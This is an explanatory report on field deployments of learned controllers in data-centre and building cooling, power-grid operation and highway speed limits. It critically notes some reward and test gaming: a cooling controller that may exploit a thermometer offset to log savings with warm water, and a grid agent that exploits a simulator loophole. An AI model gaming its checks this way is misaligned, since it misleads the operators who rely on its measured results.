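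The savings don't include the chillers' energy use. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, so it could have shifted some energy use to equipment that the measure doesn't cover. Zhan and colleagues checked for this by comparing the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water before and after the policy took over. Neither changed noticeably, which makes a large shift unlikely, but they give no figure for chiller power.

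On the 22-server test rig, the policy and the methods it was compared with each ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two other RL methods used little energy but broke the limit. Zhan and colleagues report that their policy never broke it and was more efficient than the MPC method from Google's server-floor experiment. They also multiplied the cold-aisle penalty by 5 and by 10, with little effect on energy use and no violations. This suggests that the results aren't very sensitive to the penalty weight, although six-hour runs can't show much about rare events.

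### How much production evidence is there?

The published savings don't form a ranking, because each percentage is a share of something different.

| Source | Reported saving | Measured on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | up to 40% | cooling energy | recommendations switched off |
| Gamble and Gao | about 30% | power per ton of cooling | performance before AI control |
| Meta | 20% | supply-fan energy | previous airflow control |
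| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | cooling-unit energy relative to server energy | separate control of each unit |

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classifies 63 papers, of which 28 propose ways to control a data centre's cooling or computing. Of those 28, eighteen tested their method only in simulation or on recorded workloads, two used a test rig or field trial, and three reported results from a production facility. The cooling studies that used deep RL claimed savings of roughly 7–27%, but their baselines and measurement boundaries differed too much to show which methods work best.

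These counts are approximate because one person classified the papers from their abstracts and the search returned at most ten results per query. The review estimates that the simulation-only share could be from 46% to 82%. It also notes that companies publish too few of their results, so more controllers may be in service than the literature suggests. Rawat similarly finds that field applications of RL are rare across industries and that few are adequately documented.

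None of the 28 control studies accounted for water use, which makes Meta's 4% figure unusual. They also didn't account for the possibility that people use more computing when it becomes cheaper. Suppose a controller cuts a site's energy use from 100 to 99 units, computing becomes 1% cheaper, and customers respond by buying 0.5% more of it. Energy use then rises to about 99.5 units, which cancels half the saving. The review found no dataset for estimating how much customers actually respond.

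## What happened when the cooling controller was tried in commercial buildings?

Luo and colleagues ran their cooling controller, BCOOLER, in two commercial chiller plants. It is much better documented than Google's data-centre systems, because they published its algorithm, its test results and a long account of what went wrong. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a single building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Demand for cooling in these buildings changes with the number of people inside, whereas in a Google data centre it is fairly steady.

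A chiller plant moves heat from one loop of water to another. The first carries cold water to the buildings, where fans blow air across coils filled with it, and brings the water back warmer. In the chiller, a compressor drives a refrigeration cycle that moves the heat into the second loop, which carries it to a cooling tower. There some of the water evaporates into outdoor air and takes the heat with it. In cold weather some plants can cool the water without running the compressors, which engineers call free cooling. Large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, so the controller must choose how many to run and how hard. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant*, Guo, Coffman and Barooah (2022) explain that these on/off choices make the plant hard for model predictive control (MPC) to optimise. Their RL controller cut energy costs by about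 8%, but only in simulation.

Both real plants normally ran on a sequence of operations, a set of hand-written rules for starting and stopping equipment and choosing its setpoints. Trane's version of these rules was the baseline in the tests and the fallback controller.

### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Of BCOOLER's 12 settings, seven are continuous (five temperatures, a flow rate and a pressure difference) and five are numbers of machines to run. Trying just four values for each continuous setting would give about 7 million combinations, but 59 constraints on the settings themselves rule out most of these combinations. The software builds combinations one setting at a time and drops forbidden values before moving to the next. It samples more values close to the current setting than far from it, so it can make fine adjustments and the occasional large change. About 100,000 combinations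 remain.

Another 24 constraints apply to sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. To predict these, the software uses ten neural networks that have the same structure but started training from different random weights. For every combination, each network predicts 25 numbers: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and, for each of the 24 constraints, the highest or lowest value that the reading will reach in that time. The average of the ten predictions is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. The filter adds α times the uncertainty to the estimate for an upper limit, or subtracts it for a lower one, and discards any combination that would cross the limit. On most steps, BCOOLER then picks the surviving combination with the highest value of

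score = −(predicted power) − α × uncertainty

On the 5% of steps when it explores (about 14 a day), the sign of the uncertainty changes, so an uncertain combination now gets a bonus, and BCOOLER picks at random with these probabilities:

score = −(predicted power) + α × uncertainty

probability of combination i = exp(β × scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × scoreⱼ)

Luo and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. Suppose that the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and that three combinations remain:

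| Combination | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.5 |
| B | 290 ± 20 | 44.2 ± 0.6 |
| C | 280 ± 5 | 44.7 ± 0.6 |

C uses the least power but fails the filter, because 44.7 + 0.6 is over the limit. On an ordinary step, BCOOLER picks A because its pessimistic power estimate is 305 kW, compared with 310 kW for B. On an exploring step, the optimistic estimates are 295 kW for A and 270 kW for B, so BCOOLER chooses B with 56% probability. Even when exploring, it chooses only among combinations that have passed the filter.

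With α at 1, the safety margin is modest. If the prediction errors followed a bell curve with the estimated spread, a combination that barely passed would still break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of the 24 limits on readings, but not of the 59 limits on settings. They considered penalties instead but found it very hard to get specific values for them.

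### Testing on alternate days

Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER and Trane's rules daily over a three-month test at each site, because a hot week can easily hide a saving of 10%. A week has an odd number of days, so strict alternation gives each controller every day of the week once a fortnight. They discarded the first two hours after each change so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The overall saving is the average of these differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

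Two hours may be too short. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 104 papers on field tests in buildings, suggests that heat stored in a building's structure can distort short tests. If one controller lets a building warm up slightly, the next one has extra heat to remove, and the effect can last for several days. With daily alternation, some of the energy needed to remove heat left by BCOOLER could therefore be counted against the baseline. Grouping the hours by load reduces this problem, because a warmer building needs more cooling and the baseline's hours are then compared with BCOOLER's hours at the same higher load. The grouping also prevents BCOOLER from scoring well simply by supplying less cooling.

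Weighting by time raises a smaller problem. Suppose BCOOLER cuts power from 100 to 85 kW in mild hours, which make up 60% of the test, and from 300 to 285 kW in hot hours. The savings are 15% and 5%, with a time-weighted average of 11%, but the plant's total energy use falls by only 8.3%. Luo and colleagues don't say whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. BCOOLER did save a larger percentage at low loads, so averaging percentages would have overstated the total savings.

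### Savings of 9% and 13%

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site, which Rawat identifies as the university, and 13% less at the other. Trane's rules were probably harder to beat than those in an average plant, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites for the tests.

At one site, which ran from July to November 2021 with a pause in August, the cumulative saving grew. Luo and colleagues offer three explanations: the networks had more data, engineers fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. The third could account for much of the growth, because BCOOLER saved most when the weather was cool and the load was low. In hot weather the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves fewer ways to share the work between them. A plant in a hot climate might therefore save less than these two did.

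Some of the savings came from changing the temperature of the water going from the cooling tower to the chillers. In a sample of comparable hours, Trane's rules kept the setpoint for this temperature fixed, while BCOOLER usually chose a lower one. The plant as a whole used less power, as expected from the trade-off between towers and chillers.

The evidence on comfort is indirect. Luo and colleagues conclude that occupants stayed as comfortable as before because BCOOLER respected the building managers' limits, but those limits apply to sensor readings, not to what people felt. BCOOLER also met them only "most of the time", about as often as the rules did. The reward covers only the plant's energy use, not that of the buildings themselves. If BCOOLER supplied warmer water, the buildings' fans may have had to move more air to provide the same cooling, and the 9% and 13% savings would not include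 that extra electricity.

The tests also don't show which parts of BCOOLER produced the savings, which matters because BCOOLER was not purely a learned controller. To measure the effect of one component, Luo and colleagues would have had to run BCOOLER with and without it, each for long enough to cover a similar range of weather. The plants also kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as their heat exchangers get dirty and recover it at once when someone cleans them, and several times during the tests engineers changed the software that passes commands to the equipment. Three months was enough to compare BCOOLER with the rules, but not to compare many versions of BCOOLER with each other.

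### What went wrong

Because the plants' logs varied so little, early versions of the networks ignored the settings. Luo and colleagues detected this by taking a recorded situation, changing one setting and checking whether the prediction changed as it should. In one plant's logs, for example, running two chillers used more power than running one when the load was 200 tons, but less when it was 800 tons. A network that predicts the same power for one chiller as for two hasn't learned this. The team combined a few dozen such tests into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

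The researchers cut the number of readings from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions its own inputs, so that the networks would use the settings. A prediction of water flow, for example, may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings from near the pump. They favoured settings that directly affect the quantity being predicted and avoided readings likely to confuse cause and effect. They accepted that this sometimes reduced ordinary accuracy.

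Even then, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser pumps, which draw a lot of power, affected total power use. Luo and colleagues therefore stopped training on data from Trane's rules and used only data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had only about a tenth as much of it.

Choosing how many chillers to run posed a different problem, because the limit on switching them lasted two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues made this choice with a hand-written rule based on engineering knowledge and past data, then used the networks to set everything else. Chillers use more power than any other machines in the plant, but nobody knows how much of the saving came from the rule.

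The limits took a long time to get right. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every limit in advance. Some limits were complicated, such as a temperature limit that depended on six other quantities, including measurements and values that the manager could change. Limits also conflicted, so on some steps the filters removed every combination and engineers had to work out which limits were incompatible. In other cases, Trane's rules produced a sensible action that BCOOLER's limits prohibited. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax such limits. This was reasonable, but it makes the compliance figures harder to interpret because some limits changed during the tests.

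Some sensor readings were missing, stuck at one value or physically impossible, and some were in different units from the limits they were meant to be checked against. The software could fill a short gap with a recent measurement. Other faults were discovered only after BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

### When Trane's rules took over

Trane's rules controlled each plant by default. The building management system accepted BCOOLER's settings only after an operator had switched AI control on. It also ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before passing it to the equipment.

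Control could return to the rules automatically or by hand:

- BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance.
- BCOOLER produced no action, because of a software fault or conflicting limits.
- The BCOOLER team or Trane was uncomfortable with its recommendations and switched it off.

After a manual shutdown, Trane had to switch AI control back on by hand. This made BCOOLER easier to stop than to restart, which is sensible when a working fallback is available.

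Luo and colleagues don't report how often any of these happened. The number would help readers judge the savings as well as the safety. If BCOOLER tended to lose control in difficult conditions, the comparison would leave out some of its worst hours. The first automatic check relies on the same sensors as BCOOLER, so it can't detect a violation that those sensors miss.

### When two thermometers disagreed

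Each chiller uses its own thermometer to reach its setpoint, but the limit on water temperature applies to a different thermometer, in the shared supply pipe. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, the limit was 45 °F and the chiller's thermometer read 2 degrees higher than the one in the pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced a pipe reading of 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to use a setpoint of 47 °F, which raised the pipe reading to the 45 °F limit and reduced the chiller's work.

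Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, in which BCOOLER corrected for a badly calibrated sensor. That is right if the thermometer in the pipe was the accurate one. If the chiller's thermometer was accurate, the water was 2 degrees too warm:

| Accurate thermometer | Actual temperature with a 45 °F setpoint | Actual temperature with a 47 °F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| In the supply pipe | 43 °F | 45 °F |
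| In the chiller | 45 °F | 47 °F |

BCOOLER could not distinguish the two cases, because it learned how the setpoint affects the reading in the pipe, and that relationship is the same in both. The energy data would not have helped much either, because warming the water by 2 degrees reduces the chiller's work in both.

Their account doesn't explain how they determined which thermometer was wrong. It could plausibly have been the chiller's, since their records show a sudden jump when someone recalibrated the chillers' thermometers. The two sensors are also in slightly different places, so a small difference between their readings is normal.

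If the thermometer in the pipe reads too low, BCOOLER supplies water that is too warm, and the test records an energy saving with no violation. The automatic handover doesn't help, because the reading it checks is within the limit. A thermometer that reads too high leads BCOOLER to make the water colder than necessary, and the wasted energy shows up on the meter.

A fixed chiller setpoint of 45 °F would have kept the water within the limit whichever thermometer was accurate, although it would have wasted energy in the first case. BCOOLER was allowed to vary the setpoint from 40 to 52 °F, but engineers could have lowered the maximum to 45 °F until they had checked both thermometers against a third.

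### Later trials in buildings

Rawat describes the BCOOLER tests as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Trane has since acquired BrainBox AI, whose software controls heating and cooling. Rogerson reports in *AWS and Trane accelerate building efficiency* that the software cut energy use by nearly 15% at three Amazon grocery fulfilment centres, more than double the project's targets. Climate Control News reports in *Groundbreaking AI deployment* that the companies planned to extend it to more than 30 US sites during 2026. These figures come from the companies and provide little evidence about RL, since software that "autonomously optimises" a building could use RL, MPC or something else.

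Most of the independent evidence is on MPC. Khabbazi and colleagues found 69 papers on field tests of MPC in commercial buildings and 11 on RL. Across both methods and all building types, they judged that 71% of the papers used test designs that may give unreliable results. They calculated average savings only from tests that compared the new controller with a measured baseline, covered all or most of a building, and lasted at least a week. For commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 15%, weighted toward longer tests. BCOOLER's savings of 9% and 13% are a little lower, though its tests lasted longer than most. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings, and Luo and colleagues give none for BCOOLER's.

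Testing a controller in only a few rooms can overstate its savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate a building in which an advanced controller heats one quarter of the floor area for five cold days. Heating that part costs $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%. But the cooler area draws heat from the rest of the building, which costs $1.21 more to heat, so the real saving is $0.62. If the controlled room has no outside walls, floor or roof, there may be no real saving at all. BCOOLER's tests avoided this error because they measured the energy use of the whole plant.

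The most careful recent comparison took place in a house. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for a month in an occupied home in Indiana, where it adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, and after correcting for the weather:

| Method | Energy saving | 95% confidence interval | Discomfort reports | Estimated setup time in another house |
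|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 20.9% | 2.6–38.3% | 3 | 6 days |
| MPC | 18.1% | 4.4–30.9% | not given; comfort acceptable | 9 days |

The intervals overlap too much to tell which method saves more. RL also kept the house cooler, which saves energy under any controller, so part of its saving may have come from making the house less comfortable. RL's clearest advantage was its shorter setup time, but this is an estimate based on one house and one version of each method. Mulayim and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where RL saved 48% and a form of MPC saved slightly more than 50%. Failures there often came from communication errors between software components rather than from the control algorithms.

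In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a digital twin of an occupied home and then ran it in the home without further training. Underfloor heating responds slowly, so the policy had to act well before a room became too cold or too warm. It kept temperatures within the comfort limits during part of a heating season. This shows that a policy trained in a simulation of a building can work in the real building, but not necessarily that it saves energy.

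*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer RL controller for hotels. Since September 2026 it has run on 104 air-conditioning units, but only in shadow mode, where it recommends valve positions that the units don't carry out. It has no energy result so far, partly because an energy meter needs repair. Like BCOOLER, it first had trouble learning the effects of its actions. An early simulator, built from building records, predicted that opening the cooling valve would reduce energy use on 26 of 45 units. In the records, valves are open when rooms are hot, so a model that only looks up similar moments can make an open valve look like a cause of the heat rather than a response to it. Ali and colleagues later dropped the simulator and trained the controller directly on recorded operation. They also decided not to reward energy use below a target, because a permanently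 closed valve would have earned that reward while the rooms overheated.

The planned live test resembles BCOOLER's, with the old and new controllers running on alternate days. Fixed rules will stop a valve from moving more than 10 percentage points in one step, and a unit will automatically be taken off RL control if its measured violation rate reaches 60%. That threshold seems lenient, because it lets a unit break its limits more than half the time. Ali and colleagues estimate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and that a 5% saving would take about four months.

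Setting up each building separately remains expensive. Luo and colleagues needed long discussions with engineers and managers to define the limits at their two sites, and Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 13 of 104 papers discussed the costs or difficulties of installing and maintaining such systems. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues have organised a contest, described in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), for controllers that can work in buildings they were not trained on. Entrants train their controllers on six simulated buildings, and the organisers score the controllers on six others with different layouts and weather. The final deadline is in January 2027, after which the organisers plan trials at four real sites.

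## How is a stable power grid turned into a reward?

Energy meters measured most of what the designers of the cooling controllers wanted, but no meter measures a power grid's stability. The nearest measure is each line's loading, the power it carries as a percentage of the most it can safely carry. But a single fault can still cause a blackout when every line is below 100%, so a controller has to do more than keep loadings low.

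### How an overload spreads and a switch stops it

A line that carries too much power overheats and sags, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power shifts immediately to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. This is a cascading failure, and it can end in a blackout.

Operators can't send power along a chosen line. It divides among all the routes between a generator and its consumers, with more flowing where the electrical resistance is lower. Operators can, however, change the routes. Suppose a power station at A supplies 90 megawatts (MW) to town B and 150 MW to town C, and three electrically identical lines join the three places in a triangle. Two-thirds of each town's power takes the direct line, and one-third goes the long way round through the other town. Line A–B therefore carries 60 MW for B and 50 MW for C, which is 110% of its 100 MW limit.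 Opening a switch on line B–C closes both detours:

| Line | Limit (MW) | Flow before (MW) | Flow after (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 100 | 110 (110%) | 90 (90%) |
| A–C | 160 | 130 (81%) | 150 (94%) |
| B–C | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0 |

If nobody acted, line A–B would disconnect and all 240 MW would move to line A–C, putting it at 150% of its limit, and both towns would soon lose power. The switch avoids this without using extra fuel, but it removes B's second route, so B would lose power at once if a storm brought down line A–B.

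Operators can also redirect power by splitting a substation, which keeps every line in service. Each line, generator and group of consumers there connects to one of two busbars, which are heavy metal conductors. The substation is a single junction when everything connects to the same busbar, and it behaves as two when the connections are divided between them. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) count up to 2ᴺ arrangements for N connections, or 1,024 for a substation with ten. Half of these are duplicates, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing.

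The usual alternative is redispatch, which means paying some generators to produce more and others less. In the example, 15 MW of production would have to move from the station at A to a generator at B to bring line A–B down to its limit, because each megawatt moved reduces the flow on that line by only two-thirds of a megawatt.

### The competitions and their simulator

In 2019, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the white paper behind the series, rules out training on a physical network, so contestants train a controller, or agent, in RTE's simulator, Grid2Op. The organisers then test each agent there on new scenarios.

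Every five simulated minutes, the agent observes the whole grid, including the flow on each line and the power produced and consumed at each point. It can switch lines, split substations and adjust generators' output. Later editions added batteries and curtailment (turning away wind or solar power), according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022). The grids grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 186 in 2022, with over 70,000 possible switching actions.

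*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes some rules that imitate the limits of real equipment. An agent can't act too often on the same equipment, and it must wait several hours before reconnecting a line after a fault. In one track of the 2020 competition, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. A typical run lasts a week, or 2,016 steps, but ends early if any consumers lose power.

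### What the score counts

The score starts from an operating cost. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore* calculates the cost of each step as

price × (losses + redispatch + battery use + curtailment)

The quantities are in megawatt-hours, and the price is that of the most expensive generator running. If the price is €40 per MWh and the example grid loses 6 MW as heat, the losses cost €20 per step. Redispatching 15 MW costs another €100 per step, because the formula includes both the increase at B and the decrease at A. Opening line B–C has no direct cost, but it raises losses by about 4%, which adds less than €1 per step.

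After a blackout, the agent also pays for all the electricity the grid still had to deliver. In the example, a blackout with a day left costs €230,400. Cutting off B alone would cost just as much, because any loss of supply ends the run. Real operators sometimes disconnect a few customers to keep power on for the rest, but this score gives an agent no reason to do so.

A blackout also costs less the later in the week it happens. Redispatching 15 MW all week would cost an agent €201,600, more than a blackout 20 hours before the end. Under this formula, an agent that finishes the week must keep its other costs fairly low to be sure of scoring better than one that fails, although Serré and colleagues expect it to always score better.

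The organisers then convert costs to a common scale. In 2020, a score of −100 meant an immediate blackout, 0 meant matching an agent that did nothing, and 80 meant finishing the week. Agents could earn the last 20 points by reducing operating costs further. In *0 Score Issue*, a post on the competition forum, djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent that had survived a whole scenario scored 0. An organiser explained that an agent that did nothing would also have survived it, and that djmax008's agent hadn't reduced losses.

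### Training rewards compared with the score

Contestants could choose their own training reward. RTE warned against using the operating cost directly, since agents maximise rewards and the cost should be minimised. Grid2Op includes a similar reward that penalises losses and redispatch.

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared six training rewards. Four of them give these values in the example, before and after line B–C opens:

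| Reward based on | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 while the grid runs, 0 when it fails | 1 | 1 |
| Spare capacity | 2 − highest loading | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Loading and open lines | exp(−(highest loading − 0.5) − 0.5 × open lines) | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Losses | consumption ÷ generation − 0.9 | 0.076 | 0.075 |

(The third formula is slightly different when several lines are overloaded.)

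Only the spare-capacity reward rises immediately when the agent opens the switch. The third reward falls because its penalty for an open line outweighs the benefit of ending the overload. With the other three rewards, the blackout that follows if the switch stays closed is the only signal from which an agent can learn to open it.

The spare-capacity reward gives as much credit for lowering the highest loading from 60% to 50% as for lowering it from 110% to 100%, although the first change does little to prevent a blackout and may require expensive redispatch. The survival reward ignores cost, so a week of constant redispatch earns as much as a week in which switching at no cost was enough.

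The survival reward still worked best. On a simulated grid with 14 substations, agents with this reward lasted an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps at their peak. The average was 7,486 with the third reward, 6,705 with the reward based on losses, and 4,484 with a weighted sum of four objectives. Zetto and colleagues think the more complex rewards distracted the agents with secondary goals. But the survival reward had an advantage, because they also measured success by survival and their method picks the action that leads to the longest simulated survival. A test based on operating cost might have ranked the rewards differently.

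The winner of the 2020 competition also trained on survival time alone. Marot and colleagues report that no team earned the 20 points for reducing losses, and wonder whether the incentive was too weak or the task too hard.

### What the winning agents have in common

In 2020, all the top teams cut the list of 70,000 actions to 1,000 or fewer. Baidu's winning team selected 1,000 with simple expert rules, and Huawei's team, second in the track with the opponent, used 200. On the 14-substation grid, though, Zetto and colleagues got better results with 203 actions than with 142 or 82, perhaps because the shorter lists left out unusual arrangements that help in an emergency.

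Most agents also do nothing until a line comes close to its limit. Zetto and colleagues trace this threshold to a winning entry from 2019 and set their own at 98% of the limit. The threshold prevents pointless switching and makes learning easier. If an agent acts on only 20 of a week's 2,016 steps, it has to learn the effects of 20 decisions instead of 2,016. But an agent with only this rule can't prepare for trouble while line loadings are still low.

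Before acting, the agents check candidate actions in a simulator. All of the top ten teams in both tracks of the 2020 competition did this. Typically the learned policy proposes several actions, the simulator predicts the line loadings after each one, and the agent picks the action with the best result. The simulator can't predict sudden faults. Its predictions are probably also more accurate in a competition than on a real grid, because Grid2Op both makes the predictions and simulates the grid on which the agents are tested.

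Many of the remaining actions follow fixed rules. For example, many agents reconnect a line as soon as they are allowed to and return the grid to its original layout when possible.

### Raising an alarm for the operator

RTE wanted assistants for its operators, not a fully autonomous controller, so the 2021 competition, "L2RPN with Trust", required agents to warn an operator in advance when they weren't confident of keeping the grid running. An agent that raised an alarm at every step would never miss a failure, but its alarms would be useless. Each alarm therefore used up part of a limited budget, which represented the operator's attention.

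The alarm became part of the objective in the 2023 score, which RTE's code (RTE, 2023) calculated from operating cost, the use of renewable energy and "assistant confidence", which depended on the agent's alerts. This rewards an agent for predicting its own failures, but it doesn't test whether a person could have prevented them in the time available. The 2026 score has no alarm component. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.8 times an operating score plus 0.2 times a score for using renewable energy.

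### How much does learning add?

Because the strongest agents combine learning with rules and simulation, a high score is weak evidence for learning by itself. A few comparisons help to separate them:

| Test | Best with learning | Best without learned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 competition, opponent disconnecting lines | 59.26 points | 41.38 points |
| 2020 competition, varying shares of renewables | 51.06 points | 49.32 points |
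| Tree search on 14 substations | 7,250 steps | 7,220 steps |

The first row is the best evidence that learning helps, although the teams also differed in skill and computing power. Even there, all the agents failed in nine of the 24 test weeks, mostly in winter, when demand is high. Huawei's agent allows a cleaner comparison. Its expert system scored 40–45 points, a neural network that imitated the expert system scored about 40, and further training with RL raised the network's score to nearly 50.

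Imitating an expert system can help agents keep a power grid running longer. Fabrizio and colleagues gave every power line its own learner, with another learner choosing which one should act. Without expert demonstrations, the agents survived an average of 1,985 of 8,064 steps in validation runs. A version with demonstrations survived 5,667, even though it lacked another training aid that the first version had.

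The third row comes from Zetto and colleagues' work of August 2026, which adapts AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go. Their agent builds a tree of possible futures, with up to 250 simulations per decision. At each branch it tries the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × P × √(visits to this state) ÷ (1 + visits to this action)

P is a neural network's estimate of how promising the action is, and c controls how much the search explores. The best version survived 98.43% of the steps, compared with 91.80% for a strong conventional RL agent and 10.5% for doing nothing, but it needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the conventional agent. In a separate comparison, removing the learned guidance barely affected survival. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the search and the physics-based rules may contribute more to performance than the learned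 policy does.

In November 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues reported good results with no learned policy at all. Their controller proposes actions with approximate formulas, such as this one for opening a line:

new flow = old flow + L × flow on the opened line

The factor L depends on the layout of the grid. In the triangle, L is −1 for line A–B and +1 for line A–C, so opening B–C moves 20 MW from one to the other. The controller then runs a simulation, called a rollout, of each candidate action's effects over ten minutes, assuming no further action, and compares the resulting overloads, curtailment and redispatch.

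On a grid with 186 lines, it finished 189 of 208 weeks in the final test, with a score of 64.39. In the earlier validation round it had finished only 184 but scored 72.93, so survival and the score again moved in opposite directions. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components. Those for proposing and ranking actions brought no detectable benefit, and the one for choosing actions performed worse after training than before.

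Part of the controller's success depends on a loophole in the simulation. The simulated opponent can attack a region only when all its target lines there are in service, so the controller keeps one of them disconnected. In 764 local test runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed runs from 679 to 706, so most runs would have succeeded without it. On a real grid, a disconnected line wouldn't stop a storm from bringing down another one, and it would leave the grid with less backup.

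Learning may be more useful for replacing slow simulations. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of the grid, to predict the highest line loading after each action. These predictions give an initial ranking of the actions, called a physics-informed prior, which the agent combines with its learned preferences. The network learns the physics from simulated examples and has no physical equations built in.

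On a grid with 36 substations, this agent earned about 95% of the reward of an exhaustive one-step search. It took 0.9 milliseconds per step and the search took 184, though both are fast enough for decisions every five minutes. The agent kept the largest grid running for an average of 435 of about 2,016 steps, or a day and a half of a test week. Conventional RL averaged 113 steps, while a specialised agent derived from a winning 2023 entry averaged 718. Each average covers only five test weeks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

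How the neural network represents the grid also affects how well it performs. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) compared ten types of graph on the 14-substation grid, keeping the learning method and the list of actions the same. Agents with a compact graph, which has one node for each busbar in use, completed 96.7% of the test runs. A network without a graph completed 92.9%, but its results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be partly chance. Agents with the most detailed graph completed the fewest, at 86.7%.

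### What has reached control rooms

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an RL prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company in China. The prototype is designed to keep voltages within their permitted range and reduce losses without overloading lines. People appear to make the final decision. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* describes a similar system called Grid Mind and presents its output as support for operators.

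Controlling grid voltage may not need RL. In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) used 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid to train agents that adjust power-plant voltages in a simulator. The reward penalised violations of operating limits and added a bonus once they were all gone. Training failed without the bonus, but took about 900 steps with a bonus of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the agent was learning mainly from the final, successful action. They therefore collected successful actions by random trial and trained a network to imitate them, without RL. The imitator failed on 21 of 1,000 test cases and the RL agent on 22. Both solved the rest with a single action, so RL's ability to plan ahead was of little use.

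A newer Chinese pilot seems to give the software more authority. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes an RL system on Xinchang County's local grid. When solar output surged on 12 June, the system ordered hydropower units to stop and automatically changed how five lines operated. Xinhua mentions no human approval. It reports that the area's renewable energy consumption rate rose by about 32% in a year, but without a comparison area, we can't tell how much of this came from the controller.

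张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, describe an AI assistant in nearby Hangzhou that drafts plans for moving load away from overloaded equipment, though people still issue the orders. Staff say the assistant saves at least half an hour compared with planning by hand. The article doesn't mention RL.

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions to recommend switching actions up to a day ahead. The tool uses optimisation rather than RL to search for a range of good but different plans. *GridOptions Tool* (2024) reports that these plans were significantly better than the ones operators already knew. Operators compare the options, make every decision and arrange the switching themselves.

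Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. All of them completed the test tasks, some with help, and their average trust score was 69 out of 100. The test included no cases where the tool gave poor advice, so it doesn't show whether operators would notice a mistake.

| System | Uses RL? | Who makes the final decision? |
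|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu voltage control | Yes | Apparently operators |
| Xinchang local grid | Yes | Apparently the software, in the case reported |
| Hangzhou assistant | Not reported | Control-room staff |
| TenneT's GridOptions | No | Operators |

Great Britain's system operator, NESO, has also studied tools for optimising switching. Simplified models are fast enough for managing overloads, but NESO found that tools with full electrical models are still too slow for decisions within the day. Their basic user interfaces also make them less effective in a control room.

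## How did a learned controller come to set speed limits on a Tennessee highway?

A learned controller has set the legal speed limit on Interstate 24 near Nashville since 8 March 2024, whereas several of the grid tools only advise operators. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*. It covers 17 miles of a road that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Electronic signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound.

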